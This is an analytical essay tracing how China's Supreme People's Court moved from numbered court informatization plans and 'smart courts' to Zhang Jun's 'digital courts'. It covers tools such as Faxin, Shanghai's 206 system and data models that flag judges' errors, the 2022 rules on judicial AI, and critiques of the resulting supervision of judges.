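# China's Supreme People's Court: from numbered informatization plans to "digital courts"

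## Court informatization and version 3.0 (to 2018)

Court informatization (法院信息化) is the official Chinese term for bringing computers, networks and data systems into the work of the courts. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), the country's highest court, plans this work nationally and measures its progress in numbered versions, each defined by a state that the whole court system should reach. Zhou Qiang, SPC president from 2013 to 2023, pursued versions 3.0 and 4.0 under the name "smart courts" (智慧法院). His successor, Zhang Jun, speaks of "digital courts" (数字法院) and is moving all courts onto one national system. Artificial intelligence entered the plans midway through Zhou's first term, as one item in a long list of equipment.

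The SPC sits at the top of four levels of courts and directs the administration of the roughly 3,500 courts below it. Its judicial interpretations are not legislation, but they function as law in practice, as *China's E-Justice Revolution* (2021) explains. To computerize the courts, it has mostly used softer instruments: five-year plans, which set tasks, and "opinions", which tell courts in general terms what to build. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, calls this method fragmented experimentation, because the centre sets principles and local courts try out the details. In its plan for 2013–2017, the SPC kept new information management systems for itself but let local courts develop their own applications if these met national technical standards. Few courts could write such software. According to Zheng, in *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts*, their technicians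 could fix a judge's computer but lacked the resources and skills to design algorithms. So the courts turned to companies such as iFlytek, Thunisoft, Alibaba and Tencent, often choosing one in their own region.

In two early pilots, the high court of Jilin province put every type of case and every stage of proceedings online, while the high court of Zhejiang worked with Alibaba on a system only for disputes over purchases on Alibaba's shopping sites. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which opened in August 2017 to hear internet disputes online, followed the Zhejiang model. Alibaba was both its technical partner and a party to most of the disputes.

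### What the version numbers meant

The clearest definitions come from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body that publishes a yearly report on court informatization. *Development of China's Court Informatization in 2016 and Prospect for 2017* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes version 2.0 by its "connectivity" and version 3.0 as "data-centered". In other words, the task in 2.0 was to connect every court to a network, and the task in 3.0 was to use the data the network collected. Version 1.0 must then be the stage before the national network, when courts acquired their first computers and a few built local networks. Zheng traces that stage to 1986, when the SPC's president told the legislature that research on computers in court management had begun, and to 1995, when a court in Nanjing tested an intranet.

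Plans and versions do not match one to one. The SPC's first plan under Zhou ran from 2013 to 2017 and overlapped with the next, which ran from 2016 to 2020. The second plan covered most of version 3.0 in 55 tasks, ranging from overall design to ensuring that people used the systems. The SPC later began revising its plan every year and moving the five-year period forward.

Zhou (2016) set the target date for 3.0 in *最高人民法院工作报告*, the SPC's annual work report to the legislature, which asked courts to strive for an intelligent information system with full coverage, mobile access and reliable security by the end of 2017. Officially, they met the target. China Daily's *China sets up smart court system* (2018) reported the conclusion, given at the launch of a CASS report on 7 February 2018, that China had established its smart court system. The SPC was more careful later, claiming in its plan for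 2019–2023 only that the "main body" of 3.0 was in place. An SPC research report declared the phase complete in 2022.

### What 3.0 required of the courts

The courts built their dedicated network first. By November 2016 it connected all 3,520 courts and 9,277 tribunals, the small outposts of the basic courts, according to an SPC white paper reproduced in China Daily's *China issues white paper on judicial reform of Chinese courts* (2017). By then 99% of courts also had a case management system, which records each main step of a case, stores the file, warns when a time limit is close and lets supervisors follow progress. From the start, online case handling was a way to monitor judges as well as a convenience for them. Zhou wanted trials and enforcement to "leave traces" from beginning to end, so that the people who made the record would be disciplined by it.

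Paper files held back informatization because software could not search them, and clerks were scanning whole files only after cases had ended. In 2016 the SPC issued a guiding opinion that told courts to create the electronic file while the case was under way, use it at every stage, and divide the work and the cost among their departments. Papagianneas considers this opinion one of the foundations of all later developments, since electronic files are the raw material for any algorithm. The CASS report for 2016, *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), acknowledges that online systems at first increased judges' workload, that some judges had to enter the same information on several platforms, and that some resisted. The law had also not settled whether an electronic file had the same force as a paper one.

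Data collection went faster. The SPC's central data platform opened on 1 July 2014 and by October 2015 covered the cases of every court, with updates every five minutes. At the end of 2016 it held 95.33 million cases and was growing by 50,000 to 60,000 a day, according to the CASS report, and it had replaced the nearly 70-year practice of compiling statistics by hand. A year later it held 122 million cases.

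Four national websites turned part of this material outward:

- China Judgments Online opened in 2013. The SPC told all courts to upload their decisions and in 2016 tightened the rules, with exceptions such as cases that involve minors or national security. The site held 15.7 million decisions by February 2016.
- China Judicial Process Information Online, from 2014, lets the parties check the state of their case, contact the judge and receive documents.
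- China Enforcement Information Online, also from 2014, publishes enforcement proceedings and a list of people who have defaulted on their obligations.
- China Court Trial Online streams hearings. Papagianneas dates it to December 2013, while Tian and colleagues count it among the novelties of 2016, the year in which the SPC began to stream its own hearings.

The official purpose of publishing judgments was openness. Papagianneas doubts that a database of judgments does much for public trust and, drawing on work by Björn Ahl and Daniel Sprick, thinks it is more useful to superiors, who can compare how lower courts reason and decide. From 2021 the SPC cut back what the public could find on China Judgments Online, which fits that reading. By then, the judgments had also become reference and training material for software.

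### The 2017 opinion

In April 2017 the SPC brought these projects together in its Opinion on Accelerating Smart Court Construction. Zhou had prepared for it at a symposium on 23 February, where he told courts to concentrate on solving problems and on what the public wanted (Jiang 2017, *SPC head*). The opinion defines a smart court by three aims: handling all court business online, disclosing the whole process within the limits of the law, and offering "all-round intelligent services" to judges, litigants, the public and government departments. Xu Jianfeng, who ran the SPC's information centre, repeated these aims that November in Xinhua's *China expands smart court system* (2017).

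Much of the opinion concerns infrastructure, such as secure links between networks, a single internal platform for all of a court's applications, and data protection. The first aim also includes supervision, because a fully digital process should allow "full traceability, dynamic oversight" and early warnings. Under the third aim, courts were to use AI and big data to give judges more accurate help, relieve them of routine work, guide litigants, and make decisions more "scientific". Papagianneas finds the text general and lacking in detail, but reads it as a signal that the period of optional pilots had ended and every court now had to take part.

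Zhou's 2016 report had already defined the smart court by a list of technologies, with AI last, after the internet, cloud computing and big data. The SPC did not issue an opinion devoted to AI until 2022. Until then, the main barrier to AI deciding cases was that the individual tools were designed to make suggestions to a judge.

### Faxin and the search for similar cases

Chinese judges are not bound by earlier judgments, but the SPC regarded inconsistent decisions in similar cases as a longstanding problem. Its first national software to address this was Faxin (法信), a legal research platform that it began developing in 2012 and opened in March 2016. Within a year, Faxin held more than 20 million judgments, cases and legal texts.

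In the early version, court staff uploaded basic information about a new case. According to the CASS report, the software broke this information into elements, labeled them, and returned related cases, laws and regulations. Shanghai's courts had been using a similar system, C2J, since 2012. It split judgments into parts, matched their keywords, estimated how similar two judgments were, and showed the judge the closest ones.

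Faxin 2.0, released around 2020, removed most of the manual input. It runs within a court's case-handling platform and works from the electronic file. The system identifies the legal relationship, the facts and the points in dispute, and combines them into what the developers call a "portrait" of the case. It then suggests earlier cases in order of rank, starting with the SPC's guiding cases, followed by "typical" cases and then reference cases from provincial high courts. It also shows the applicable provisions and their revision history. The judge checks the labels and corrects any errors.

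In August 2017 the SPC required judges to search for similar cases that their own court had decided or was deciding, and to write a report on the results, using Faxin and other platforms. Zheng points out that this also protected judges, because a judge whose decision is consistent with similar ones is harder to blame. Some local systems also warned judges when their drafts departed from earlier judgments, so a research aid became a form of supervision.

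The tools were not very good. Official media reported that a similar-case alert system, which went into service in January 2018, was 63.7% accurate overall and 85.5% accurate for the ten most common types of civil and criminal case. *China's E-Justice Revolution* calls the system "quite unpopular" with judges and parties and says the technology was then too crude to be useful. Speech recognition was more readily accepted. iFlytek's courtroom transcription passed an SPC expert review in December 2016, and the company said it cut trial time by 30%, though some judges and lawyers doubted that it could handle dialects.

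### Shanghai's 206 system

The most ambitious tool of the period dealt with criminal evidence. On 6 February 2017 Meng Jianzhu, head of the Communist Party commission that oversees courts, prosecutors and police, assigned the Shanghai High People's Court to build it, and the project was numbered after that date. The tool was meant to support a reform, announced by the Party in 2014, under which the facts of a case would be settled at trial instead of by the police file. iFlytek supplied the technology and assigned more than 300 technicians, 79 of whom worked at the court.

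The court's president described the system that October in Cui (2017), in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Legal staff write checklists of the evidence that a given crime requires at each stage, from the opening of the case to the trial. By October 2017 they had 1,039 such standards for seven crimes.
2. Investigators enter their evidence. Character and speech recognition turn scans and recordings into text, and language software extracts people, facts and the relations between them.
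3. The system compares each item with the checklist, then compares the items with one another.
4. It alerts the officer in charge to defects, contradictions and breaches of procedure.
5. The file moves to prosecutors and judges over a shared platform. At the hearing, as Zheng describes it, screens show a piece of evidence when a speaker mentions it, and the system gives its view on whether the whole chain meets the legal standard of proof.

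A trial run began on 3 May 2017 in six courts, six prosecutors' offices and thirteen police units, and covered homicide, theft, telecom fraud and illegal deposit-taking. By the end of October the system had taken in 65 cases with 20,192 pieces of evidence and had found 48 flaws, an average of about 310 pieces of evidence and fewer than one flaw per case. Cui counts this as early success, but the figures don't show how many flaws the system missed, or how many of the 48 a careful prosecutor would have caught anyway.

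Human users made the final decision, but not always freely. In the version for prosecutors, someone who orders an arrest against the system's recommendation may have to justify the decision or face a later check. Guizhou province had already gone beyond recommendations by barring evidence that failed the preset standard from the next stage of the case.

### Consistency, efficiency and the question of reform

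AI was still a small part of court informatization. The Shanghai courts alone ran 35 subsystems to assist judges, most of them for search, hearings and management. The official case for adding AI was that it would make courts more efficient and more consistent. The average caseload per judge had risen from 20 a year in 1981 to 85 in 2015, which made efficiency a pressing concern. On consistency, Cui argued that judges inevitably differ, that software can hold them to a more uniform standard, and that a machine has no desires or attachments for anyone to exploit. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because officials wrote the evidence standards and judges wrote the decisions from which the software learned.

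Critics thought that the courts were buying technology instead of making harder changes. The China Story's *Smart Courts* compares the technology to a "cheat code" for bypassing structural reform, which takes far longer and requires people to absorb new norms and behave differently. Its example is criminal evidence, a long-standing weakness of Chinese justice that better software alone will not fix.

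Zhou answered at the February 2017 symposium that reform and smart courts were two wheels of one bicycle or two wings of one bird, and that technology would drive reform forward. His claim has some support, since institutional reforms did proceed in the same years. From May 2015, courts had to register every case that met the legal conditions. Court leaders stopped signing off judgments in cases they had not heard. A new selection process cut the number of judges by 43%.

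Judicial reform and informatization sometimes conflicted. The reforms were meant to free judges from local interference and bureaucratic control, but according to Zheng, the software made it easier for superiors to monitor and grade them. The 206 system is probably the best example for Zhou's view, because it used software to press the police, who outrank the courts in practice, to meet the courts' evidence standards. But police and prosecutors resisted the extra work, and the pilot figures do not show whether judges became more willing to reject evidence.

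## Version 4.0 and the first rules on AI (2019 to early 2023)

By 2019 nearly every Chinese court had software for its main tasks, but each had bought or built much of it separately. Courts had paid for the same functions several times and often could not use one another's data. In its informatization plan for 2019–2023, the SPC turned to common design and standards. It revised the plan to match its general reform programme for the same years and used an internal and a third-party evaluation to find where courts had fallen short.

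Progress was uneven, as the figures in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Informatization of Chinese Courts in 2019 and Outlook for 2020* (2020) show. In 2019, 97.8% of courts accepted filings online, but only 66.9% let parties exchange evidence online and 58.2% could hold hearings online. Litigants filed about 5.15 million cases online, a third of all first-instance civil, commercial and administrative cases. Of the 32 high courts, 26 had software to assess their judges' workload, three more than the year before.

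Also in 2019, the SPC adopted a General Guideline on Comprehensively Promoting Judicial Artificial Intelligence, along with an index for rating smart courts and 14 technical standards. The CASS report presents the package as guidance for building tools such as catalogues of electronic files, mobile litigation platforms and a judicial blockchain. The AI it describes from that year was modest: text recognition, speech recognition and machine translation, which the SPC offered to courts through a shared cloud. Central training of the speech models raised the accuracy of Mandarin transcription by an average of only 1.5%, but sharing models was new for courts that had previously depended on the companies they hired.

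### What version 4.0 added

The next plan, for 2021–2025, made version 4.0 the goal. The Star's *China’s courts use data analytics and blockchain evidence storage* (2021) reported that courts were to reach this "fourth generation of smart court" by 2025. The plans continued to overlap. In April 2022, Zhou chaired a meeting that reviewed another five-year plan, for 2022–2026, according to the Supreme People's Court's *Top court to fully propel smart court construction* (2022).

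Version 3.0 had been data-centred, while the SPC called version 4.0 knowledge-centred. The text of a judgment and the date of a hearing are data. To make use of them, software also needs knowledge, such as which facts make up an offence, which provision applies and which earlier cases involved the same dispute. Faxin's case "portraits" and the evidence checklists in Shanghai's 206 system already contained such knowledge, but each belonged to one product. Version 4.0 was meant to make it a common resource.

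The SPC wanted two shared components for this. One was a judicial data platform (司法数据中台), a layer between the courts' databases and their applications, so that all applications could use the same records. The other was the "smart court brain" (智慧法院大脑), which would hold the legal knowledge and AI that applications use. Article 14 of the SPC's December 2022 opinions on AI required courts to build and connect databases, a data service platform, a knowledge base, an AI engine, a knowledge service platform and a blockchain platform. The SPC did not specify which parts belonged to which component, but it is fairly clear from the names that the first two served the data platform and the next three the brain.

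The courts had plenty of data to draw on. By 2022 the national data platform held 270 million cases, more than double the total at the end of 2017, according to SPC vice-president Yang (2022) in *Enhancing Integration of Digital Technology and Court Work*.

### Joining thousands of separate systems

The SPC could not install these components everywhere, partly because financial rules require it and local courts to spend their technology budgets separately. Each court therefore builds, runs and manages its own systems. *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at the SPC's Information Center, describes the Center's response to this problem and puts the number of these "autonomous" systems in the tens of thousands. A local court's first duty is to meet the needs of its own jurisdiction, and it supplies data and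 support to higher courts only as far as its capacity allows.

Their design therefore has two parallel tracks. On the lower track, courts at every level keep developing their own systems. On the upper track, the SPC does most of the work of connecting these systems, through six kinds of integration: infrastructure, data, knowledge, applications, services and portals. Suppose a county court judge opens a loan dispute in the court's own software. Roughly, the shared network carries the electronic file, common data formats make it readable elsewhere, and the shared knowledge base links it to the relevant law. The local program can then use a national tool, such as a search for similar cases, and the judge can reach everything through one entry page.

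Some of these national tools are what the engineers call backbone systems, mature products that the SPC promotes to courts across the country. It looks for candidates among local systems with good results. It also writes plans, designs and standards for local developers, researches problems that no single court could solve, and collects operating data to measure how well the whole system runs. Xu and colleagues describe the underlying problem as balancing order and vitality, because too many rules make the systems rigid and too few make them chaotic.

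This design was realistic, but it left the SPC dependent on courts whose technology budgets it did not control. Papagianneas (2021), in *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China’s Smart Court Systems*, found no typical smart court. Progress was uneven partly because provincial budgets differed, and reliance on local technology companies increased the risk of incompatible systems.

### Zhejiang's province-wide digital court

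Zhejiang's high court went further than linking local systems. From 2018 it merged 84 of them into one platform for case handling and office work, which by 2021 served all 106 courts in the province and about 15,000 staff. It called the result a province-wide "digital court" (全域数字法院), so the term was in use before Zhang Jun took over the SPC and before Shanghai made it known in a rather different sense.

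In *Building a “Provincial Digital Court”* (Li, 2022), the court's president described three steps: put everyone on one platform, eliminate paper, then add AI. Li reported that the first step was complete and the second nearly complete, with 99% of cases handled without paper and a 14.1% gain in efficiency. From the start of the pandemic in 2020 until the speech, Zhejiang's courts accepted 1.275 million cases online and mediated 1.502 million, but held only 34,000 hearings online. All of these figures come from the court itself, and Li does not explain how it measured efficiency.

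The third step was at an earlier stage. Its main example was Xiaozhi, an AI assistant for disputes over bank loans, which analyses the file, summarizes the points in dispute during the hearing and drafts the judgment. It seems to be the assistant that Alibaba developed and a Hangzhou district court first used in September 2019. Gao Min (2022), in a Zhejiang newspaper report on the reform, describes a hearing in the same court at which Xiaozhi dealt with ten cases at once. One judge sat on the bench, screens took the place of the parties, and the assistant ran the proceedings, starting with the parties' identities. The hearing took 30 minutes, whereas ten separate hearings would have taken at least two days. These were about the easiest cases to choose, since the facts were simple and the same bank had brought all ten.

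Estimates of the general time saving differ. Li puts it at 56.4% over 3,237 financial cases, while Gao gives 39.4%. The two figures may refer to different versions or periods, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on either. Gao also reports that 70% of the platform's suggestions of similar cases were accurate, so a judge still has a lot to check.

Zhejiang had a "digital court brain" too, though the one Li describes was mainly a management tool. It displayed the caseload and performance of every region, court, division and judge on one screen. Li told the audience that computers could assist judges but not replace them, and six months later the SPC made that a national rule.

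### The December 2022 opinions on AI

The SPC issued its Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields (法发〔2022〕33号) on 8 December 2022 and published them the next day. Their 20 articles both promote and limit the use of AI.

The SPC said that by 2025 courts should have a largely complete set of AI applications that noticeably reduces judges' clerical work. By 2030, AI should support the whole judicial process at a high level and reduce that work substantially, under principles that the public generally accepts. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) presented the 2025 goal as a requirement, but it would be hard to hold a court to it because the SPC attached no figures to "noticeably" or "substantially".

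The permitted uses fall into four groups:

- **Handling cases.** AI may guide and review evidence, suggest laws and similar cases, assist with decisions in every type of case, and help to draft and check legal documents.
- **Clerical work.** It may sort electronic files, fill in case information, separate simple cases from complex ones, produce transcripts and help to trace debtors' property.
- **Managing courts.** It may warn that a decision deviates from the usual range, re-examine enforcement cases that a court has closed, and look for irregular conduct or signs of corruption.
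- **Services and "social governance".** It may answer questions about lawsuits and mediation, help to estimate how a suit will turn out, and warn officials of social risks.

The SPC then told courts to keep looking for new uses, so the list is open-ended. It did not exempt serious criminal cases. The SPC also named large pre-trained language models for legal work among its research priorities, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on such a model.

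Five principles govern all of this: AI must be secure and lawful; it must be fair, so that biased data or models do not distort trials; it must only assist adjudication; it must be transparent; and it must respect public order and "core socialist values". Under the transparency principle, the responsible bodies must be able to review how a system collects data, interprets legal language and arrives at a suggested ruling, in a form that people can explain, test and verify. Large language models are poorly suited to this requirement, since even their developers cannot fully explain a given output. The SPC included explainable search and reasoning among its research priorities, but it did not tell courts what to do if a useful model failed to meet the requirement.

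#### The judge decides and is responsible

The central rule, in Article 5, is that AI may not decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and that its output may serve only as a reference. The rule is based on who has the authority to judge, so a more accurate model would not weaken it. Judicial personnel must make the decision, the single judge or panel in charge must exercise the power to adjudicate, and whoever decides bears the final responsibility. Any user may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

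A judge who adopts a mistaken suggestion is responsible for the judgment. The rules are vague about everyone else, including the company that wrote the software and the court leader who bought it, and call only in general terms for a mechanism to investigate responsibility. The SPC also did not specify how much AI could help a judge. Xiaozhi could run a hearing and draft the judgment without breaking article 5, as long as a judge made the decision. A judge with ten cases to finish in half an hour might do little more than approve the drafts.

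The rule also lets courts use AI output as a reference when supervising judges. A platform at the intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan, shows what this could involve. Each court chooses which types of case the software flags, and a senior judge or a higher court decides whether to intervene. If the software detects a step that breaks the rules, it can freeze the case until the court's president allows it to continue. The Yibin court built the platform because judges were resisting supervision in the name of independence, and their superiors worried that it would look like improper interference.

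Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that such systems let courts follow the law in ordinary cases while helping their leaders find the cases they want to intervene in. The paper relies on official accounts of model projects, which show more about what courts wanted from the technology than about how judges reacted to it. Still, its argument points to a gap in article 5. Judges can ignore a suggested ruling, but their right to decline assistance does not obviously cover a warning sent to their superiors.

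#### What the opinions lack

The document is an opinion and lacks the legal force of a judicial interpretation. The SPC set no penalty for courts that break the principles and named no body with the power to approve or withdraw a system. It mentioned ethics committees, compliance reviews and security assessments as safeguards, but did not say when a court must use them or what happens after a bad result.

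The opinions require courts to explain what an AI product does and what its limits are when they put it into use, but do not require them to tell the parties that AI helped prepare a particular judgment. They also give parties no procedure for challenging such help. Someone using a court's question-and-answer service has the right to opt out, but it is much less certain that a litigant can opt out of a judge's use of a drafting tool, because the judge is the tool's user.

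### AI at the end of Zhou's presidency

The SPC was more willing to automate steps outside the judgment itself. In its May 2022 opinions on blockchain, it told courts to explore rules that would open an enforcement case automatically when a party failed to comply with a judgment. In eligible cases, smart contracts (programs that run when preset conditions are met) would search for a debtor's assets, freeze them, deduct money and pay it out. This would require fewer approvals, and a program might take a debtor's money without an official ordering each step. The safeguards were advance review and testing, and the target date was again 2025.

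Yang claimed that AI and related tools had already cut judges' clerical work by more than 30% and made trials over 20% more efficient. These are the SPC's own figures, without a published method, and they concern the least controversial kind of help. When Zhou left office in March 2023, the SPC had given AI a role at almost every stage of a case but reserved the decision for the judge. The shared "brain" was still under construction, and local courts were still paying for and running their own systems.

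## Zhang Jun and Shanghai's digital court (2023 to 2024)

The SPC's last annual report under Zhou, presented on 7 March 2023, still praised China's "intelligent courts", according to Xinhua's *'Intelligent courts' highlight of Chinese judiciary* (2023). In the next year's report, Zhang Jun spoke of "digital courts" instead. The new name reflected a new priority, searching the courts' own data for judges' mistakes. Prosecutors, whom Zhang had previously led, had tried this first.

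### From prosecutors to judges

Before he became president of the SPC, Zhang headed the Supreme People's Procuratorate. Chinese procuratorates prosecute crimes, but they also supervise the courts and can challenge a judgment or press a court to correct its procedures. In June 2022 the procuratorates held a national conference in Hangzhou on the "digital procuratorate" (数字检察). Shi and Fan (2022), who covered it for the prosecutors' newspaper, describe five data models shown there, which the organizers had picked from nearly 600 competition entries.

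Prosecutors built one model from a few dozen judgments in car insurance disputes in Shaoxing, a city in Zhejiang. No single case looked suspicious, but the same plaintiffs kept suing, and they did not own the cars. Prosecutors turned this pattern into a search rule and ran it over more than 600,000 judgments from five years. The search returned about 800, and police then found a repair shop that took over drivers' claims, inflated the damage and sued the insurers. Prosecutors used another model to check 340,000 records of online auctions held by Zhejiang's courts and found 3,636 possible breaches of procedure. They were therefore already using court data to catch the courts' errors, and Zhang told chief procurators at every level to take personal charge of such work.

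Jia Yu, who headed Zhejiang's procuratorate at the time of the Hangzhou conference, later brought the method to Shanghai as president of the city's High People's Court. Jia (2022) had described digital supervision as moving from one case to all cases of its kind, and then to the flaw in the system behind them. He later applied almost the same formula to courts, and reused a slogan from the conference, "a breakthrough in one place, shared everywhere".

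Zhang had called for a "digital revolution" in prosecutors' work, in a text for a handbook that Jia edited, and on 6 December 2023 he called for one in the courts too, in the Party newspaper *Study Times*. This was harder to carry out in the courts, which had tens of thousands of separate systems. Prosecutors across the country already worked on one network and in one case system, as a speaker pointed out in *Procuratorial Daily* (2022).

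Zhang did not promote technology at first. On a visit to a Guangzhou court in April 2023, he stressed that people unfamiliar with digital tools, such as the elderly, still needed help from staff, according to the Supreme People's Court's *SPC team visits courts in Guangdong* (2023). His earliest known use of "digital court" (数字法院) is in his annual report to the legislature on 8 March 2024, though he may well have used it before. In the report, Zhang (2024) promised to build One Network for all courts and to raise quality and efficiency through digital courts. He gave the subject one sentence and did not define the term.

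Finder and Zhu noticed in *What's New in the 2024 Supreme People's Court report* that the term "smart courts" seemed to have disappeared. But that November Zhang told a meeting of Asian chief justices about China's "smart court development", at least in the English version of his remarks in the Supreme People's Court's *Zhang Jun calls for digital empowerment for adjudication management* (2024). The SPC may have kept the older term for foreign audiences because they knew it.

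### Jia Yu's three stages and four differences

Jia (2024) gives the fullest definition in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts"), a law journal article. He divides the history into three stages: informatization from the 1990s, smart courts from the SPC's 2017 opinion, and now digital courts. He argues that in the first two stages, courts mostly moved existing work online and stored the resulting data, and that the benefits of this have almost reached their limit. A digital court uses the data in models that continuously screen cases for errors and risks at every step from filing to enforcement.

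This account oversimplifies the history. Shanghai's courts already had a warning system with 23 alert points, and the intermediate court in Taizhou, Zhejiang, used 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue alerts. Both systems appear in official books published by 2021. Jia claims four differences from earlier work, but most of them seem smaller when compared with version 4.0, which was meant to give all courts shared data and legal knowledge.

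He begins with the data. Older systems depended on what judges typed into fixed fields, so judges ended up doing work for the software. Shanghai extracts information from the text of judgments, complaints and defence statements. But Faxin and the 206 system also read case files, and version 4.0 was supposed to give all courts that ability. Shanghai's advance is in scale. It parsed 4.83 million judgments and other decisions from six years, together with related files, into more than 1.34 billion data points.

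The second claim is that a digital court is one integrated system, whereas earlier projects produced a patchwork. Integration was already a central aim of version 4.0, and Zhejiang's "digital court" already ran on one platform. Shanghai built its models on a common technical base, but only for one city's courts, a much easier job than the SPC's.

Jia's third difference, that judges help design the tools, is the most convincing. Usually, a court department listed its needs and a company wrote the software, often without understanding how judges work, and some expensive systems then went almost unused. In Shanghai, a judge who has encountered a problem proposes a rule for detecting it and helps build and test the model. The 206 system's checklists were a precedent, but version 4.0 had no comparable way for an ordinary judge to start the development of a tool.

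The last claim is that courts share every model, whereas they used to build systems for themselves. The SPC's engineers also wanted courts to share when they looked for good local systems to spread nationally, but Shanghai's courts share single rules, which are easier to pass on than whole case systems. This requires the other court's data to have the same form, as it does among Shanghai's courts but often did not between provinces.

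### How an application scenario works

Shanghai calls each of these narrow rules an application scenario (应用场景). Implementing one involves breaking case files into data that software can search, turning the rule into a model, and embedding the model in the system where judges handle their cases. Judges build models on a visual platform that requires little programming. They can also draw on more than 140 kinds of outside data, including company closures, vehicle records and social insurance.

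One of Jia's examples concerns debtors. A court can bar people who have not paid a judgment from luxury spending, which includes air travel, and 14.16 million people were under such bans in January 2024. When a debtor pays, the court should lift the ban, but sometimes nobody does. Under Shanghai's six-step procedure, a scenario to fix this would develop roughly as follows:

1. **Proposal.** A judge suggests a rule: find people whose enforcement case is complete but whose ban is still active.
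2. **Modelling.** The project team builds the model, runs it on its own court's past cases and checks each result by hand. Someone who has paid one creditor may still be lawfully barred over another debt, so the rule has to match the case as well as the person.
3. **Citywide review.** If the results are accurate enough, the team runs the model on past cases from all of Shanghai, and each court checks its own. The courts now have a list of bans to lift.
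4. **Embedding.** After a further assessment, the model goes into the case system on trial. When a judge completes an enforcement case, a prompt appears to lift the ban within the time limit.
5. **Feedback.** Judges report whether the prompts helped, and the team adjusts the rule. The model must perform well for a set period before the court accepts it.
6. **Improvement or withdrawal.** If the prompts come too often, seldom help or never appear, the team has to revise the model. If that fails, or nobody needs it any longer, the court removes it.

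The software compares two lists and sends a reminder, and the judge lifts the ban. This is hardly artificial intelligence, but it is useful because it corrects old mistakes and then prevents new ones.

Other scenarios detect problems that a judge could not see from one case file. A civil court may award compensation for a loss that a criminal court has already ordered the offender to repay. Several people injured in the same accident may together be awarded more than the compulsory insurance limit. A couple may divorce to move property out of a creditor's reach. One model for detecting sham lawsuits produced 923 leads on people who appeared to have forged car sale agreements so they could collect the auction proceeds of Shanghai number plates that had belonged to defunct companies.

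Some models serve other authorities. Shanghai's courts can send the tax office a list of property sales in which the parties seem to have understated the price, or let the transport authorities check drivers for violent offences. They also supply banks with information about lawsuits against small companies, so that a company does not lose access to credit over a minor case. Zhang reported that a Shanghai scheme of this kind had helped 122 small firms obtain 320 million yuan in loans within half a year.

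By June 2024 Shanghai's courts had proposed more than 6,000 scenarios, built 1,390 models, put over 590 into wider use and embedded over 320 in the case system. About one proposal in nineteen reached the case system, which suggests either strict selection or many weak proposals (judges may have felt obliged to submit some). These figures measure activity and do not show the share of warnings that were false, the errors that the models missed, the number of judgments that courts corrected or the time that judges spent answering prompts. The SPC's plan for 2021–2025 set a target of 90% accuracy for tools that assist judges, but Jia reports no accuracy rate for any model, although the six steps depend on measuring it. Jia writes that the courts dealt with the 923 leads according to law, but does not say how many turned out to be fraud.

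### Review by court leaders

The models were part of Zhang's wider effort to manage judges more tightly. Under Zhou, court leaders had stopped signing off on judgments in cases they had not heard. The SPC now concluded that some courts had delegated power and neglected supervision, which led to inconsistent judgments and elementary mistakes. In early September 2023, Zhang presented review by court leaders (阅核) as a remedy. Some courts were already piloting it.

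An annex to his 2024 report explains how this differs from the old system of approval. A court or division president who disagrees with a proposed judgment cannot change it directly. The president can suggest that the judges deliberate again, refer the case to a meeting of specialist judges, or have it sent to the court's adjudication committee, whose decision binds everyone. The system records each step, and the president is responsible for supervision. Each court decides which cases need review.

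The judge formally keeps the decision but may find it hard to hold out against a superior who can keep sending the case back and has a say in the judge's career. In *Supreme People’s Court’s Top Keywords in 2023 and Their Impact in 2024* (2024), Susan Finder, who writes the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, suspected a "repurposed approval system". Her suspicion seems fair, although the written record at least makes it harder for a leader to interfere unseen.

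Court leaders cannot read everything, as judges handled an average of 357 cases each in 2023, up from 187 in 2017. The data models pick out the cases that deserve attention, which Jia calls "smart review". For example, Shanghai's software found that the clients of certain lawyers and other representatives received suspended sentences far more often than usual, which might be a sign of corruption. It put those representatives on a watch list and alerted court leaders to their cases, which the leaders then had to review within a set time. A high rate could also mean that a lawyer is good or takes on mostly minor cases. The rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so much depends on how leaders follow up on the alerts.

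Two other projects were meant to make judgments more consistent before anyone had to review them:

- The **People's Court Case Library** (人民法院案例库) holds the SPC's guiding cases and others that it has approved as references. Faxin searches millions of judgments of mixed quality, whereas the library is small and selective. Judges must consult it before they decide a case, and must give reasons if they depart from a similar case in it. If the reasons are sound, the new case may join the library or replace the old one.
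- The **judges' question service** (法答网) opened on the courts' internal network on 1 July 2023. Judges in lower courts submit questions of law and experts in higher courts answer them. By March 2024 it had received 280,000 questions and answered 230,000, and the SPC had used them in revising or drafting 27 interpretations and other documents.

In both, people select the cases and write the answers. Shanghai's models can then show a judge such guidance when it is relevant. For instance, when a judge is handling a case about drunk driving, counterfeit goods or an employee's reward for an invention, some models show how typical cases were resolved.

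### Judges under constant watch

The sharpest criticism came from Shanghai, in Fan Chuanming's (2024) *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Panoptic View"). Fan compares digital supervision to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without being seen. Michel Foucault later used the panopticon as a model of modern power, in which people who might be watched at any moment learn to watch themselves.

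Fan, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes that superiors used to see a draft before the judgment or a file after it, and much of what happened in between stayed in the judge's office. Now judges and their supervisors use the same platform, which splits a case into small steps, records each one and compares it with a standard. The software issues no alerts as long as the judge conforms, but judges know that someone could be watching, and they cannot watch their supervisors in return.

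This visibility matters because courts use the records in appraisals that affect pay, promotion and discipline, so it is safest for judges to follow the system. Fan thinks this leads to "formal" uniformity, in which judgments agree because judges fear standing out. In Fan's view, worthwhile consistency comes from applying the same principles, which sometimes requires a judge to treat a case differently from those it resembles. If judges stop doing that, the law also loses a way to develop from below.

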